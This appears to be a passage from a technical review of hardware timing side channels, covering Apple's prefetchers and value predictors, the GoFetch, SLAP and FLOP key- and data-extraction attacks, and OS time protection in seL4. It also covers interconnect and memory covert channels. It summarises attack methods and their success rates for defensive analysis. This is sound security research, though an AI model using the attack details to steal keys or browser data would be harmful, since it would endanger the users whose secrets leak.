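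According to *Augury*, the prefetcher started only when a program moved through a list of memory addresses and followed each one. Cryptographic code rarely does that, so the danger seemed limited. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *GoFetch*, repeated the experiments on the M1 and found that a single read of one cache line was enough to start the prefetcher, even if the program didn't follow any addresses.

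Researchers worked out the prefetcher's rule. When a line enters the L1 cache and the prefetcher hasn't recently scanned it, the prefetcher treats each 8-byte piece as a possible address. It ignores the top byte and checks whether the next 24 bits match the same bits of the line's own address, meaning the value would point into the same 4-gigabyte region. If they match, and the prefetcher hasn't recently fetched that address, it copies the data there into the L2 cache, along with the neighboring line. It does this for any program, including one that doesn't use the value as an address.

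An attacker who can choose a program's input can use this to leak secrets that are not addresses. Cryptographic code often uses a constant-time swap, which exchanges two lists if a secret bit is 1 and leaves them alone if it is 0, while running the same instructions on the same addresses either way. Suppose the attacker can fill the second list with a value that looks like an address. If the swap happens, that value moves to the first list, and when the attacker makes the processor reload the first list from memory, the prefetcher fetches the address. If the swap does not happen, no fetch occurs. The attacker learns the secret bit by watching the cache.

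The attack on RSA decryption in the Go programming language works on the same principle. An RSA key depends on two secret prime numbers, and decryption starts by dividing the incoming message by one of them and keeping the remainder. If the message is smaller than the prime, the remainder is the message itself, so any address-like value in it survives; otherwise the remainder looks random. The attacker can therefore test whether the prime is above or below a chosen number, and each test yields one bit. Once the attacker has 560 of the prime's 1,024 bits, they can compute the rest with a known mathematical method. The whole attack took 49 minutes on average.

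Chen and colleagues also extracted keys from three other constant-time programs. The attack on a Diffie-Hellman key exchange in the OpenSSL library took about 2.3 hours. The attack on Kyber, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, took 59 minutes of measurement and about 5 hours of calculation. The attack on Dilithium, a related signature scheme, took about 10 hours of measurement and 5 hours of calculation. In every case, the attacker was an unprivileged program that ran on the same machine as the victim and shared no memory with it.

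The group found similar behavior on the M2 and M3. Intel's 13th-generation chips also have such a prefetcher, but it started only in the more restricted conditions described in *Augury*, so these attacks did not work on it. According to a December 2024 update on the *GoFetch* website, the researchers have since worked out how Intel's version operates and can extract information from it even when the supposed address is invalid.

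### Predicting addresses and values

Researchers have found two more mechanisms in Apple chips that let the processor compute with its guess, whereas a prefetcher only brings data closer. The first is a load address predictor, which guesses where an instruction will read next. *SLAP* (Kim, Genkin and Yarom, 2025) tested for one by timing a series of reads in which each address depended on the result of the previous read, which should have forced the processor to do them in order. On the M1, reads took the same time whether or not their addresses followed a regular pattern. On the performance cores of the M2, reads with a regular pattern became much faster after about 120 reads, and on those of the M3 after about 320. Further tests showed that the M2 and M3 were guessing addresses.

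If the predictor guesses wrong, the processor may spend as long as 600 cycles computing on data the program never requested. The predictor handles steps of at most 255 bytes, so it can reach only data close to the last address it saw. But if an attacker has placed an address in that nearby data, the processor will also load from that address, which lets the attack read anything in the same program's memory. In the Safari browser, the group used the predictor to read strings belonging to other websites, including text from a Gmail inbox.

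The second mechanism is value prediction, one of the seven classes. In *FLOP*, Kim, Chuang and colleagues (2025) found a load value predictor on Apple's M3, M4 and A17 Pro chips. When a read instruction keeps returning the same value, the processor starts to predict that value and continues without waiting for the read to finish. This roughly halved the running time of 500 dependent reads of a constant on the M3.

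The predictor learns any value of up to 4 bytes, but for 8-byte reads, the size of an address, it predicts only zero. Kim and colleagues conjecture that Apple meant this to stop it from learning addresses. They got around the limit by having it predict a small number that the program used to choose among several addresses. About 250 repetitions trained it reliably, and the processor then worked on a stale value for up to 330 cycles. In Chrome, they trained the predictor on both the number that selects a function and the number that Chrome checks to confirm the function's type. The processor then briefly ran the wrong function, which treated an ordinary integer as an address. The Chrome attack was slow, at 0.30 bits per second with a median accuracy of about 81 percent.

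| Apple chip | Year | Data memory-dependent prefetcher | Load address predictor | Load value predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 2020 | Yes | No | No |
| M2 | 2022 | Yes | Yes | No |
| M3 | 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This is the clearest evidence I know of for the successive-chips claim, because each generation in one product line has a predictor that the previous one lacked. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues named value prediction as a class two years before the M3 went on sale, but they underestimated what it would leak. They expected it to reveal whether two values were equal, whereas the real attacks used wrong guesses to read arbitrary memory. They overestimated the leak from prefetchers, since the real one on the M1 leaks only through values that look like addresses, which is less than the published design would have allowed. Their seven classes did not include load address prediction,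 although researchers and companies had already proposed it.

Among the other classes, manufacturers had already shipped limited forms of computation simplification and pipeline compression by 2021, and researchers had attacked both. Tests by outsiders suggested that some Intel chips skip certain redundant writes, as silent stores would. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues knew of no effort to build register-file compression, and none of the later attacks described here exploits it or computation reuse.

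The Apple table also counts predictors rather than state shared between security domains. Kim and colleagues did not manage to train the value predictor from an ordinary program and have it mispredict inside the operating system. Their browser attacks and the ones in *SLAP* worked within a single address space. These chips clearly gained hidden state that leaks, but the experiments don't show how much of it separate domains share. That leaves a gap in the evidence that new openings between domains keep appearing, though the risk is the same for anyone who runs untrusted code next to private data in one process.

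### Leaks that separating domains does not stop

Dividing or wiping hardware doesn't help if the attacker's code and the secret are in the same domain. The attacks on browsers depended on this. Safari can put an attacker's page in the same process as a page the user is logged in to, so the attacker's code can train a predictor and use it on memory that the hardware treats as part of the same program.

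Site Isolation puts most secrets out of reach in Chrome, so the Chrome attack had to start from a page under the same registered domain as its target. Chrome can put such pages in one process unless the domain is on a public list of domains whose customers create their own sites. Square, which hosts online shops, was not on the list. An attacker who opened a Square shop could get Chrome to load a customer's account page in the same process as the shop's page. The group used this to read the last four digits of a saved credit card and the billing address from a test account. Adding a domain to the list would close this gap, but someone has to notice that the domain belongs there.

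Separation also fails when the leak is in how long the victim takes to answer, as in the silent-store attack in *Opening Pandora's Box*. A server encrypts data for several customers and leaves temporary values in memory between requests. The attacker asks it to encrypt a message, which overwrites those values with ones the attacker can calculate. If a new value matches the old one, the processor skips the write, which changes how long the request takes. Eight of the leftover 16-bit values are enough to reconstruct another customer's key, so the attack needs at most 8 × 65,536 = 524,288 requests.

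The time saved by skipping one write would normally be too small to notice amid the processor's other work. The group made it visible by arranging for a write that was not skipped to delay the writes behind it, which created a difference of more than 100 cycles in a run of roughly 14,000. They did this in a simulator and inserted the necessary instructions into the victim's code by hand, so a real attack would need to find similar code already there or cause the same delay from another thread. If it did, the server's response time would reveal whether the guess was right, even with a core and a cache to itself.

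Padding stops this kind of leak by making every encryption take as long as the slowest possible one, so an attacker learns nothing from the duration. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues object that this probably cancels the benefit of the optimization, and that leaking even one bit is too much when the attacker can repeat the request. The objection is strong for the padded operation itself, but it is no reason to drop the optimization for the rest of the machine's work.

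Software can sometimes remove the secret from the transmitter instead. The server could clear its temporary values between customers, or encrypt everything it writes to memory. A cryptographic program can use blinding, which combines its inputs with a random number before working on them, so that the attacker no longer controls the intermediate values. However, each optimization needs its own measure, and the 2021 group did not know how to adapt constant-time code to value prediction or register-file compression.

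Changing the optimization can be cleaner. Computation reuse, for example, can recognize a repeated calculation by its input values or by the names of the registers that hold them. Matching by value is faster but leaks the values. Matching by register name reveals only which instruction is running, which constant-time code already treats as public. The original designers reported that matching by name kept much of the speedup.

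The simplest measure is to turn on data-independent timing (DIT), an Arm processor setting that requires the duration of certain instructions not to depend on their data. In 2021, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues observed that, according to its documentation, DIT did not cover optimizations that act on the contents of memory. On the M3, however, it disables both the data memory-dependent prefetcher and the value predictor, and an ordinary program can turn it on for itself. Kim and colleagues modified Safari to do so and measured a 4.5 percent slowdown on a standard browser benchmark. On general software, the average slowdown was 0.6 percent.

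DIT does not disable the M1 and M2 prefetchers. Hector Martin, an independent developer, found another setting that does, but as of April 2024 Apple's operating system did not support it. Intel's 13th-generation chips have an equivalent of DIT that disables their prefetcher.

The M3 introduced a new predictor along with a way to turn it off, which is roughly what the one-chip claim requires of a manufacturer. The attacks still worked because neither browser had turned the predictor off. Kim and colleagues tested the setting to learn how it affected the predictor.

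In the *GoFetch* attacks, by contrast, the attacker and the victim were separate processes that shared an L2 cache. The attacker used that cache to evict the victim's data and to see what the prefetcher brought in. Neither step would work if each process had its own part of the cache. The victim's running time would still depend slightly on its secrets, though, so a cryptographic service that takes requests from strangers would have reason to turn the prefetcher off as well.

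### Testing code against chips that do not exist yet

Programmers could prepare for a new optimization if they knew which of their programs it would cause to leak secrets. Barthe, Böhme and colleagues present a tool that tests for this in *Testing side-channel security of cryptographic implementations against future microarchitectures*. A user writes a short description of what an optimization would reveal. For silent stores, this is the address and value of any write that matches what memory already holds. The tool then runs a program in an emulator on pairs of inputs that differ only in their secrets, and records what the optimization would reveal in each run. Any difference between the two records is a leak.

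The group tested 25 implementations of eight cryptographic algorithms from five libraries, using up to 100 pairs of inputs for each program and model, as time limits allowed. Every implementation leaked under at least some of the models, including those from a library that its developers had proved constant-time. Using Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, made little difference. Most of the leaks did not depend on speculative execution.

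Some of the data these optimizations would expose comes from the protections themselves. In the constant-time swap, the program turns the secret bit into a mask of all zeros or all ones. If the bit is 0, the masked values are all zero, so combining them with the originals changes nothing, and the program writes the same data back to the same places. Register-file compression would reveal the zeros, computation simplification would reveal the combining step that changes nothing, and silent stores would reveal the unchanged writes. In X25519, a widely used key exchange, any of these would expose the secret key bit by bit.

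Barthe and colleagues acknowledge that they tested models of optimizations, several of which no manufacturer is known to have built, and assumed that the attacker sees every leaked item without noise. A real attacker would instead see slight differences in running time and might not be able to recover a key.

The tests can also miss leaks. The tool chooses its inputs at random, and its model of Apple's prefetcher is based on the behavior reported in *Augury*. Under that model, it found no leak in many of the programs. But a random 8-byte value has only about a 1 in 17 million chance of passing the prefetcher's 24-bit check, whereas the *GoFetch* attackers chose their inputs so that values would pass it. Finding no leak with random inputs is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe from an attacker who can choose its inputs.

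A later project by Flanders and colleagues automatically rewrites cryptographic programs to withstand silent stores and computation simplification, two of the seven classes. Barthe and colleagues describe the resulting slowdown as significant. To use such a tool only where it is needed, programmers would have to know which optimizations a chip contains, and outside researchers had to discover Apple's prefetcher and both of its predictors by experiment.

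## The argument that shared resources are finite and can be separated

Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2018) argue in *No Security Without Time Protection* that the operating system should be responsible for stopping leaks, so that security doesn't rely on programmers finding out about each leaky optimization. Operating systems already prevent programs from reading each other's memory, whether or not the programs behave well. The paper argues that they should likewise prevent one security domain from affecting how fast another runs, which it calls time protection.

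### The premises

The case for time protection rests on five premises:

1. One domain can learn about another from the timing of hardware only if the two compete for some resource, so that one domain's use of it changes how fast the other runs.
2. A chip has a finite number of such resources.
3. Competition for a resource ends if each domain has its own part of it, or if the domains take turns and the resource returns to the same fixed state before each turn.
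4. On the chip in question, the operating system can divide or reset every one of these resources.
5. The people who write the operating system know what the resources are and how to divide or reset them.

If all five premises hold, the operating system can close every timing channel between domains on that chip. The premises that these leaks need competition and that separation ends it are close to true by definition, and nobody disputes that chips are finite. The disagreement is over whether the operating system can separate every shared resource and whether its developers have a complete list of them. Both premises depend on the particular chip and can be false.

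After surveying the published attacks, Ge (2019) identified competition as their underlying cause in *Principled Elimination of Microarchitectural Timing Channels through Operating-System Enforced Time Protection*. The survey also covers leaks outside the argument, in which a program competes with itself. For example, data it loads late in a calculation can push out data it loaded earlier. Its running time may then depend on its secrets even if no other program is using the machine. Ge mostly leaves such leaks to constant-time programming.

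Heiser (2019) states the conclusion more strongly in the slides *Security Needs a New Hardware-Software Contract*, saying that an operating system can close timing channels if and only if it can partition or reset all shared hardware. The "only if" goes too far, because a defender could also close them by taking away every clock. Ge accepts that this would work but considers the overhead too high, and the method impossible for domains that interact with the outside world. The one-chip claim depends only on the "if" part, that partitioning or resetting all shared hardware is sufficient.

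### Why a finite list is enough

People can write an unlimited number of attack programs, but each one has to receive its signal through some shared resource. Suppose domain A runs first and leaves the chip in a hidden state μ, which depends on A's secret. The operating system then resets every resource, which puts the chip in state μ₀ whatever μ was, and starts domain B at a fixed time. The speed of B's instructions depends only on μ₀ and B's own program and data. None of these depends on A's secret, so B runs identically whether the secret is 0 or 1.

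This reasoning assumes nothing about B's program, so it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But the protection fails if even one resource is missed. If the operating system resets 19 resources out of 20, an attacker can still use any number of techniques on the last one. Resources also affect each other, so resetting one alone may achieve little. In *Your Processor Leaks Information*, Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2016) found an example on Intel's Skylake chips in the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small table that stores recent translations from the addresses programs use to locations in physical memory. A channel through the TLB carried about 2.5 bits per turn, and flushing the TLB barely reduced that. The channel almost disappeared when they applied every other available flush as well, so they suspect that the chip also keeps translation data in its ordinary data cache.

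### What the hardware has to provide

In 2018, Ge and colleagues turned the argument into a list of properties that a chip must have.

| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| The operating system can divide or reset every shared resource | A resource that it can do neither to remains a channel |
| The operating system can divide any resource that domains use at the same time, and nothing else changes the division | There is no gap between users in which to reset it, and hardware that adjusts each domain's share to demand reveals the demand |
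| A resource that looks things up only by a program's own addresses serves one domain at a time and has a reset | Programs choose those addresses, so the operating system can't use them to keep domains apart |
| The documentation explains how to divide or reset each resource, and every reset takes a constant time or has a stated maximum | The operating system can't use a mechanism it doesn't know about, and a reset of varying length is itself a signal |
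| The documentation states whether a reset clears traces of data, of instructions or of their addresses | The operating system can skip resets that a given threat doesn't call for |

These requirements rule out SMT between domains on existing designs, because the threads share most of a core's parts at the same time. The operating system therefore has to give all of a core's threads to one domain or turn SMT off, as OpenBSD does by default. Ge and colleagues point out that a chip that divided all the shared parts of a core between its threads would turn the threads into something like full cores.

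Dividing and resetting can also interfere with each other. If each domain has its own part of the last-level cache, but any program may run an instruction that empties the whole cache, one domain could slow another by running that instruction. Ge and colleagues conclude that only the operating system should be able to run it.

Ge and colleagues ask for only modest documentation, because manufacturers want to keep their designs secret. A chip could have a single instruction that resets everything on the core. A later proposal for RISC-V, fence.t, does roughly this. The manufacturer would not have to describe what the instruction clears, as long as it clears everything. Ge and colleagues call the extended specification an augmented ISA, and they accept that it may differ between processors, since only a small part of the operating system depends on it.

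This bears on the claim about successive chips. If a manufacturer adds a predictor and extends the reset to cover it, the operating system stays safe even if no one outside the company knows the predictor exists. But outsiders have to trust that the reset covers everything.

### Cache coloring

Cache coloring lets an operating system divide a large cache without special hardware. It works because the operating system decides which pages of physical memory, usually 4 kilobytes each, hold each program's data, and large caches use a line's physical address to choose which set the line goes in.

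A page contains 64 lines of 64 bytes, which go into 64 consecutive cache sets. The L2 cache on Intel's 2013 Haswell chips has 512 sets, or eight groups of 64, called colors. All the lines of a given page go into the same color. If the operating system gives domain A only pages of the first four colors and domain B only pages of the other four, neither can push the other's data out of the L2 cache, even if they run at the same time.

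In general, a cache of size *S*, with *w* places in each set and a page size of *P*, has *S*/(*wP*) colors. On a Haswell chip with an 8-megabyte last-level cache, which has four equal slices, the numbers are:

| Cache | Size | Places per set | Colors |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data | 32 kilobytes | 8 | 1 |
| L2 | 256 kilobytes | 8 | 8 |
| Last-level, one slice | 2 megabytes | 16 | 32 |

The L1 cache has only one color, so the operating system cannot divide it by coloring. Coloring the other caches has drawbacks. A domain that gets half the colors also gets half the memory, whether or not it needs that much. Two domains can't share one physical copy of a library, because they would then share its colors too. If the operating system takes a color away from a domain, it has to copy the domain's pages of that color elsewhere. Coloring also conflicts with the 2-megabyte pages that some programs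 use to reduce the number of address translations. Each of these pages covers every set in the cache, so there is only one color.

Some Intel chips can divide the last-level cache in hardware, and researchers have used this to build small areas of protected memory for secrets. Ge and colleagues reject this as a general solution because it protects only programs that put their secrets in those areas.

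### Flushing and padding

The operating system can't color the L1 caches, the TLB or the branch predictors, so it has to flush them when it switches a core from one domain to another. It doesn't have to flush them when it switches between threads of the same domain.

The time a cache flush takes can leak information. When a program writes to memory, the new value usually stays in the L1 data cache for a while before the chip copies it further out. The chip has to copy out every modified line before it can empty the cache, so a flush takes longer if the previous domain wrote more.

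Suppose that a flush takes 1 microsecond if there are no modified lines and 10 nanoseconds more for each modified line. Domain A wants to send a bit to domain B. To send a 0 it modifies nothing, and to send a 1 it modifies 500 lines. A's turn always lasts 10,000 microseconds. B reads the clock at the end of one of its turns and at the start of the next, and so measures how long it was away. (The figures are illustrative, and they leave out the switch from B to A, which A can't affect.)

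| | A sends 0 | A sends 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the flush | 1 µs | 6 µs |
| B's absence with no padding | 10,001 µs | 10,006 µs |
| B's absence if the kernel waits 7 µs after the flush ends | 10,008 µs | 10,013 µs |
| B's absence if the kernel pads the whole switch to 4 µs | 10,004 µs | 10,006 µs |
| B's absence if the kernel pads the whole switch to 7 µs | 10,007 µs | 10,007 µs |

Without padding, B learns the bit even though the flush erased every trace of A from the cache. Adding a fixed wait after the flush doesn't help, because the 5-microsecond difference is still there. Instead, the kernel, the core of the operating system, has to start B at a fixed time after A's turn ended. That delay must be at least as long as the slowest possible switch, so nobody can choose a safe amount of padding unless the hardware has a stated maximum time. In this example, a cache with 512 lines needs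 at most 6.12 microseconds, so 7 is enough.

### Leaks that survived every flush

In 2016, Ge and colleagues tested whether three Intel and three Arm-based processors let an operating system reset everything on a core. On each processor, a sender and a receiver took turns on one core with SMT off. The sender encoded a random number in how much of a resource it used, such as the number of cache sets, and the receiver timed its own use of the same resource. They repeated this for the L1 data cache, the L1 instruction cache, the TLB and two parts of the branch predictor: the branch target buffer and the branch history buffer, which records whether recent branches were taken.

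They measured each channel's capacity, the average number of bits that a receiver with unlimited computing power could learn from each of the sender's turns. Noise can make a channel appear where there is none, so they also shuffled each set of measurements 1,000 times to break any link between sender and receiver, and recorded the largest capacity that resulted. They then applied every flush the chip offered and turned off whatever prefetchers and predictors they could.

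No processor passed. The table gives one surviving channel for each, in bits per turn.

| Processor | Channel | No defense | Every available defense | Largest value from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Sandy Bridge | Branch history buffer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Intel Haswell | Branch target buffer | 4.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Intel Skylake | Branch history buffer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.002 |
| Arm Cortex-A9 | L1 instruction cache | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
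| Arm Cortex-A53 | Branch history buffer | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Arm Cortex-A57 | L1 instruction cache | 6 | 2.8 | 0.34 |

Leaking even a fraction of a bit per turn matters. At 500 turns per second, 0.3 bits per turn is 150 bits per second, fast enough for a willing sender to transmit a typical RSA key in under half a minute.

The branch history channel persisted on Intel chips because they had no instruction for clearing the branch predictor. The instruction cache channel was harder to explain, since the chips could flush that cache. Ge and colleagues considered whether Intel's chips might be skipping the flush because instructions rarely change, so the cache seldom needs one. To test this, they rewrote the instructions in memory each time, which forced the chip to discard its cached copies. The leak remained on Haswell and Skylake. They suspected the instruction prefetcher, which software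 couldn't reset or turn off on any of the six chips, but they couldn't confirm this without documentation.

The evidence for the Cortex-A9 is the weakest, because noise alone could account for most of its 1.0 bit. Ge retested that design for the 2019 thesis with a different statistical measure and found all five channels closed.

In 2018, Ge and colleagues reported a similar experiment on Sandy Bridge, Haswell, Skylake and a Cortex-A53 chip. Flushing closed the data cache channel on all four, but the branch history channel survived on all four. By then Intel had responded to Spectre with a microcode update that gave operating systems some control over the branch predictor. Intel soon withdrew the original version, which closed most of the remaining channels on Haswell and Skylake. With the replacement, Ge and colleagues could no longer detect any leak on the Intel chips they tested it on.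 Ge's thesis gives figures, in thousandths of a bit per turn:

| Channel | No defense | Flushes without Intel's update | Flushes with Intel's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haswell, L1 instruction cache | 260 | 20.3 | 0.4 |
| Haswell, branch target buffer | 1,533 | 307 | 0.4 |
| Haswell, branch history buffer | 1,000 | 555 | 0.4 |
| Skylake, L1 instruction cache | 2,088 | 9.7 | 0.3 |
| Skylake, branch history buffer | 1,000 | 170 | 0.8 |

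The thesis slightly corrects the 2018 result. A trace of the branch history channel remained on both chips. It was too small for the tool to measure reliably, but the same pattern appeared in five repeated runs. The Cortex-A53, which got no such update, still leaked 0.037 bits through the branch history buffer and 0.018 bits through the instruction cache.

These results are evidence against the one-chip claim for the chips people were using, since the operating system couldn't reset everything on them. But they suggest that the problem could be fixed. Intel's update changed chips that customers already owned, and it nearly closed channels that had looked permanent two years earlier. Software had lacked a command for clearing the state. Ge and colleagues note that Arm's chips may be harder to repair after sale because they don't rely on microcode in the same way.

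### Time protection in a working operating system

In 2019, Ge and colleagues built time protection into seL4, a very small operating-system kernel whose developers had already proved that it keeps programs' memory separate. They tested the protection on a Haswell chip and a Cortex-A9.

Tests on seL4 showed that dividing the hardware between domains was not enough, because they still shared the kernel. In one test, a sender and a receiver had separate cache colors, but the sender made different requests to the kernel, which brought different parts of the kernel's code into the cache. The receiver could detect which parts were loaded, and this channel carried 395 bits per second. To close it, seL4 gives each domain its own copy of the kernel in memory of the domain's own colors. The copies still share about 9.5 kilobytes of data per core. The kernel loads all of it into the cache at every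 switch between domains, so the time it takes to reach the data later doesn't depend on what the previous domain did.

Interrupts, the signals that make the processor pause its work to respond to a device or timer, could also leak information. A sender could set a timer to go off during the receiver's turn and encode a message in its timing, which carried 0.9 bits per turn. The modified kernel lets through only the current domain's interrupts, plus the timer interrupt that ends each turn.

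When a turn ends, the kernel blocks the old domain's interrupts, switches to the new domain's kernel copy, flushes the core and loads the common data. Then it waits until the padding time is up and starts the new domain. The wait has to come after every step whose length varies, so that it can hide the variation.

The group tested this with the same kind of sender and receiver as before. The results are in thousandths of a bit per turn:

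| Resource | Haswell, no defense | Haswell, time protection | Cortex-A9, no defense | Cortex-A9, time protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 2,000 | 30.2 |
| L1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 | 2,500 | 4.9 |
| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 | 600 | 1.9 |
| Branch target buffer | 1,500 | 0.4 | 7.5 | 62.2 |
| Branch history buffer | 1,000 | 0.0 | 1,000 | 0.2 |
| L2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | not tested | not tested |

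All the protected results except the one for Haswell's L2 cache were within what noise could produce or too small for the tool to measure. Some of the noise limits were high, though. On the Cortex-A9, the branch target buffer seemed to leak more with protection than without, but noise alone could produce up to 73.5 millibits, so that test can't exclude a leak of a few hundredths of a bit. On the same processor, a sender that varied the length of the flush sent 1.4 bits per turn. Padding the switch to 62.5 microseconds reduced this to 0.21 bits, below the noise limit of 0.24. The padding removed most of the channel, but the experiment can't show that it removed all of it.

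A test of Haswell's L2 cache found a real leak even though the operating system had divided the cache by color. When Ge and colleagues turned off the data prefetcher, the leak fell from 50.5 to 6.4, and they think the instruction prefetcher, which they could not turn off, caused the rest. The coloring had apparently worked, but the signal was passing through prefetcher state that only a full flush of every cache would clear. This shows the danger of an incomplete list of shared resources, since the group found the leak while testing a different resource and would have missed it if the test hadn't happened to involve the prefetcher.

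They also ran an attack between two cores, in which a spy watches the last-level cache to recover a key from GnuPG, a widely used encryption program. With coloring, the spy could no longer see any of the victim's activity. They did not try to stop a willing sender from signaling to another core through the connections between cores and memory, because no mainstream chip could divide those connections. To confine such a sender, they assumed that only one domain runs at a time.

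### What the protection cost

On Haswell, a protected switch between domains took about 30 microseconds, compared with 0.2 for an ordinary switch and 271 for one that flushed every cache. If each turn lasts 10 milliseconds, the protected switch takes 0.3 percent of the processor's time. Most of the 30 microseconds went to flushing the L1 instruction cache. Intel had no instruction for flushing that cache alone, so the kernel executed a long series of jumps to clear it. Ge and colleagues estimate that a hardware flush would take about 1 microsecond. It would also be more reliable, since the jumps work only if the researchers guessed correctly how the cache replaces its contents.

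To measure the effect on ordinary work, they ran Splash-2, an old set of scientific programs, with half of the cache colors and with padded switches. The average slowdown was 3.4 percent on Haswell and 1.1 percent on the Cortex-A9, and the largest for any one program was 11.1 percent and 7.1 percent, respectively. The comparison may overstate the slowdown from dividing the cache, because the unprotected programs did not have to share the cache with other busy programs.

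Padding takes up a larger share of processor time when domains switch more often. On Haswell, the group padded each switch to 58.8 microseconds, which is 0.6 percent of a 10-millisecond turn but almost 6 percent of a 1-millisecond turn. They suggest that cloud providers, who mainly worry about side channels, may be able to do without padding. A browser that moves between untrusted websites many times a second would lose a much larger share of its time to padding than a server that runs each customer's virtual machine for 100 milliseconds at a time.

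## Resources that resist partitioning and flushing

Time protection in seL4 left the connections between cores and memory undivided, so it could stop a program from deliberately leaking data to another domain only by running one domain at a time. That would leave most of a 24-core server chip idle whenever a small domain runs. Similar problems arise with the arithmetic circuits that SMT threads share, the chip's power budget, and memory that domains share on purpose.

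The one-chip claim is permanently false only if one of these resources cannot be separated. If separation is possible but expensive, or needs a mechanism that engineers could add to a later chip, the claim is false for many current machines, but a manufacturer could still make it true.

### Traffic between cores

An interconnect carries requests and data between a chip's cores, its shared cache and its memory controllers. It keeps almost no record of past traffic, so there is little to flush. But its capacity is limited, so when two cores send traffic over the same link at once, one has to wait.

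Many Intel desktop chips have a ring interconnect, with the last-level cache divided into slices spread around it. A core that doesn't find a line in its private caches sends a request along the ring to the slice that holds it. Paccagnella, Luo and Fletcher (2021), in *Lord of the Ring(s)*, found by experiment when two such requests delay each other. Traffic already on the ring goes ahead of traffic waiting to join, so an observer has to pick a core and a slice where the victim's traffic has priority. They then built a covert channel in which the sender floods the ring with requests to signal a 1 and stays idle to signal a 0, while the receiver times its own reads.

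On a 3 GHz chip, the sender transmitted one bit every 750 cycles, or 4 million bits per second. The usable rate is the raw rate times 1 − *H*(*e*), where *e* is the fraction of bits that arrive wrong and *H*(*e*) is the share of information lost to errors. The usable rate was 3.35 million bits per second, which implies about 2.4 percent of the bits were wrong. A 4 GHz chip reached a usable rate of 4.14 million bits per second, enough to move a gigabyte in about 32 minutes. Both machines were otherwise idle.

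Intel's larger server chips use a grid, or mesh, instead of a ring. Dai, Paccagnella and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Mesh Around*, found contention harder to produce there, because a read from a neighboring slice may spend 50 cycles in the cache and only 2 or 3 on the interconnect. They still reached 1.53 million bits per second. Both groups assumed that the defender had already stopped domains from sharing a core and partitioned the last-level cache.

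Heiser (2019), in *Security Needs a Better Hardware-Software Contract*, expected covert channels of this kind. Interconnect traffic generally reveals neither data nor addresses, so a program has to encode information in the pattern of its accesses. Heiser concluded that an interconnect works as a covert channel but not as a side channel, and acknowledged that existing hardware offered no effective defense.

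But a victim can accidentally encode a secret in its traffic. Old versions of the encryption library libgcrypt run an extra function for every 1 in a secret key. If the function isn't in the core's private caches, fetching it causes a burst of traffic. On the ring, Dai and colleagues could tell from a single recording whether a bit was 1, with 90 percent accuracy for RSA and 94 percent for EdDSA, a signature scheme. On the mesh, a single recording per bit was enough to identify 77 percent of the bits of an RSA key and 68 percent of the bits of a secret number used in ECDSA, another signature scheme. By taking a majority vote over repeated recordings, they recovered all 1,024 bits of the RSA key with 65 recordings per bit, and the ECDSA secret with 140. If the errors are independent, a majority vote over 65 recordings that are each 77 percent accurate gets fewer than one bit in 10,000 wrong.

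These key-stealing attacks needed a system that flushes private caches whenever a core switches programs. The victim's code fits in its private caches, so after the first bit it sends little traffic unless the attacker interrupts it and the flush forces it to fetch everything again. Both groups simulated the interruptions and the flushes. Paccagnella and colleagues point out that major operating systems did not flush caches in this way, although researchers often recommend it. Such flushing protects a victim from the next program on its own core but can expose it to programs on other cores. Constant-time code, which Intel recommends, should stop the attacks on keys.

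Constant-time code doesn't prevent keystroke leaks, because handling one keystroke makes a computer run a lot of code, which causes a burst of ring traffic. Paccagnella and colleagues typed the first 100 characters of Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" speech over a remote connection, and their program on another core detected every keystroke with no false alarms. The attack needed neither flushing nor badly written cryptography, so Heiser's rule that interconnects never work as side channels is false. The rule still describes most of the risk fairly well. The attack revealed when someone typed but not what they typed, and the signal became almost invisible with more than four memory-intensive threads in the background.

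Software can weaken the channel by controlling which cores programs run on. With a victim in one corner of the mesh, an attacker inferred an RSA bit with 87 percent accuracy from the best position and 65 percent from the worst. Dai and colleagues suggest letting only the victim's own domain use the cores where an attacker would learn the most, though they don't claim that this closes the channel. In their model, for some victim positions, reserving four cores nearly eliminates the contention an attacker can see, but for others, reserving 16 helps only a little.

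Hardware could close the interconnect side channel with a fixed timetable in which each link carries only one domain's traffic at a time. With four domains, each would get a quarter of the capacity even if the other three were idle, because letting one domain use another's idle slots would reveal when the other was idle. The cache slices would also need to be separated, since two cores can compete for the same slice. Researchers have published such timetables, so separation is possible, but it would reduce bandwidth and mainstream chips don't offer it.

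### Memory bandwidth

Large servers have several memory controllers, which defenders can divide among customers. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a program on one graphics processor that detects activity on another through the main memory both use. The victim's activity changed the attacker's timing by hundreds of nanoseconds when they shared a controller, but by only a fraction of a nanosecond when they used separate ones. Separating customers this way therefore nearly eliminates the channel, although the paper did not measure how much it slows memory access. The victim can also keep using a constant 256 megabytes of memory as cover, a form of padding that uses bandwidth instead of time.

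Partitions have to follow the way the hardware links its parts. Memory chips consist of banks that can work in parallel, but giving each domain its own banks may not isolate it. Recent memory has a feature called refresh management, which pauses many banks after heavy use of one, to protect data that the activity may have disturbed. *RogueRFM* (2025) uses these pauses as a covert channel that works even if the two programs have separate banks. Giving each program a whole sub-channel, an independent section of the memory system, stops it, but most commercial servers have at most 16 sub-channels.

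Limiting each program's bandwidth is a weaker defense than dividing bandwidth among programs. *SBA* (2026), a study of attacks that slow other programs down, found that existing regulators track only total bandwidth, so a program can stay under its limit and still cause severe delays by sending all its requests to one bank. The study did not test whether this could leak data, but a sender that can slow a receiver at will could use the delays as a covert channel.

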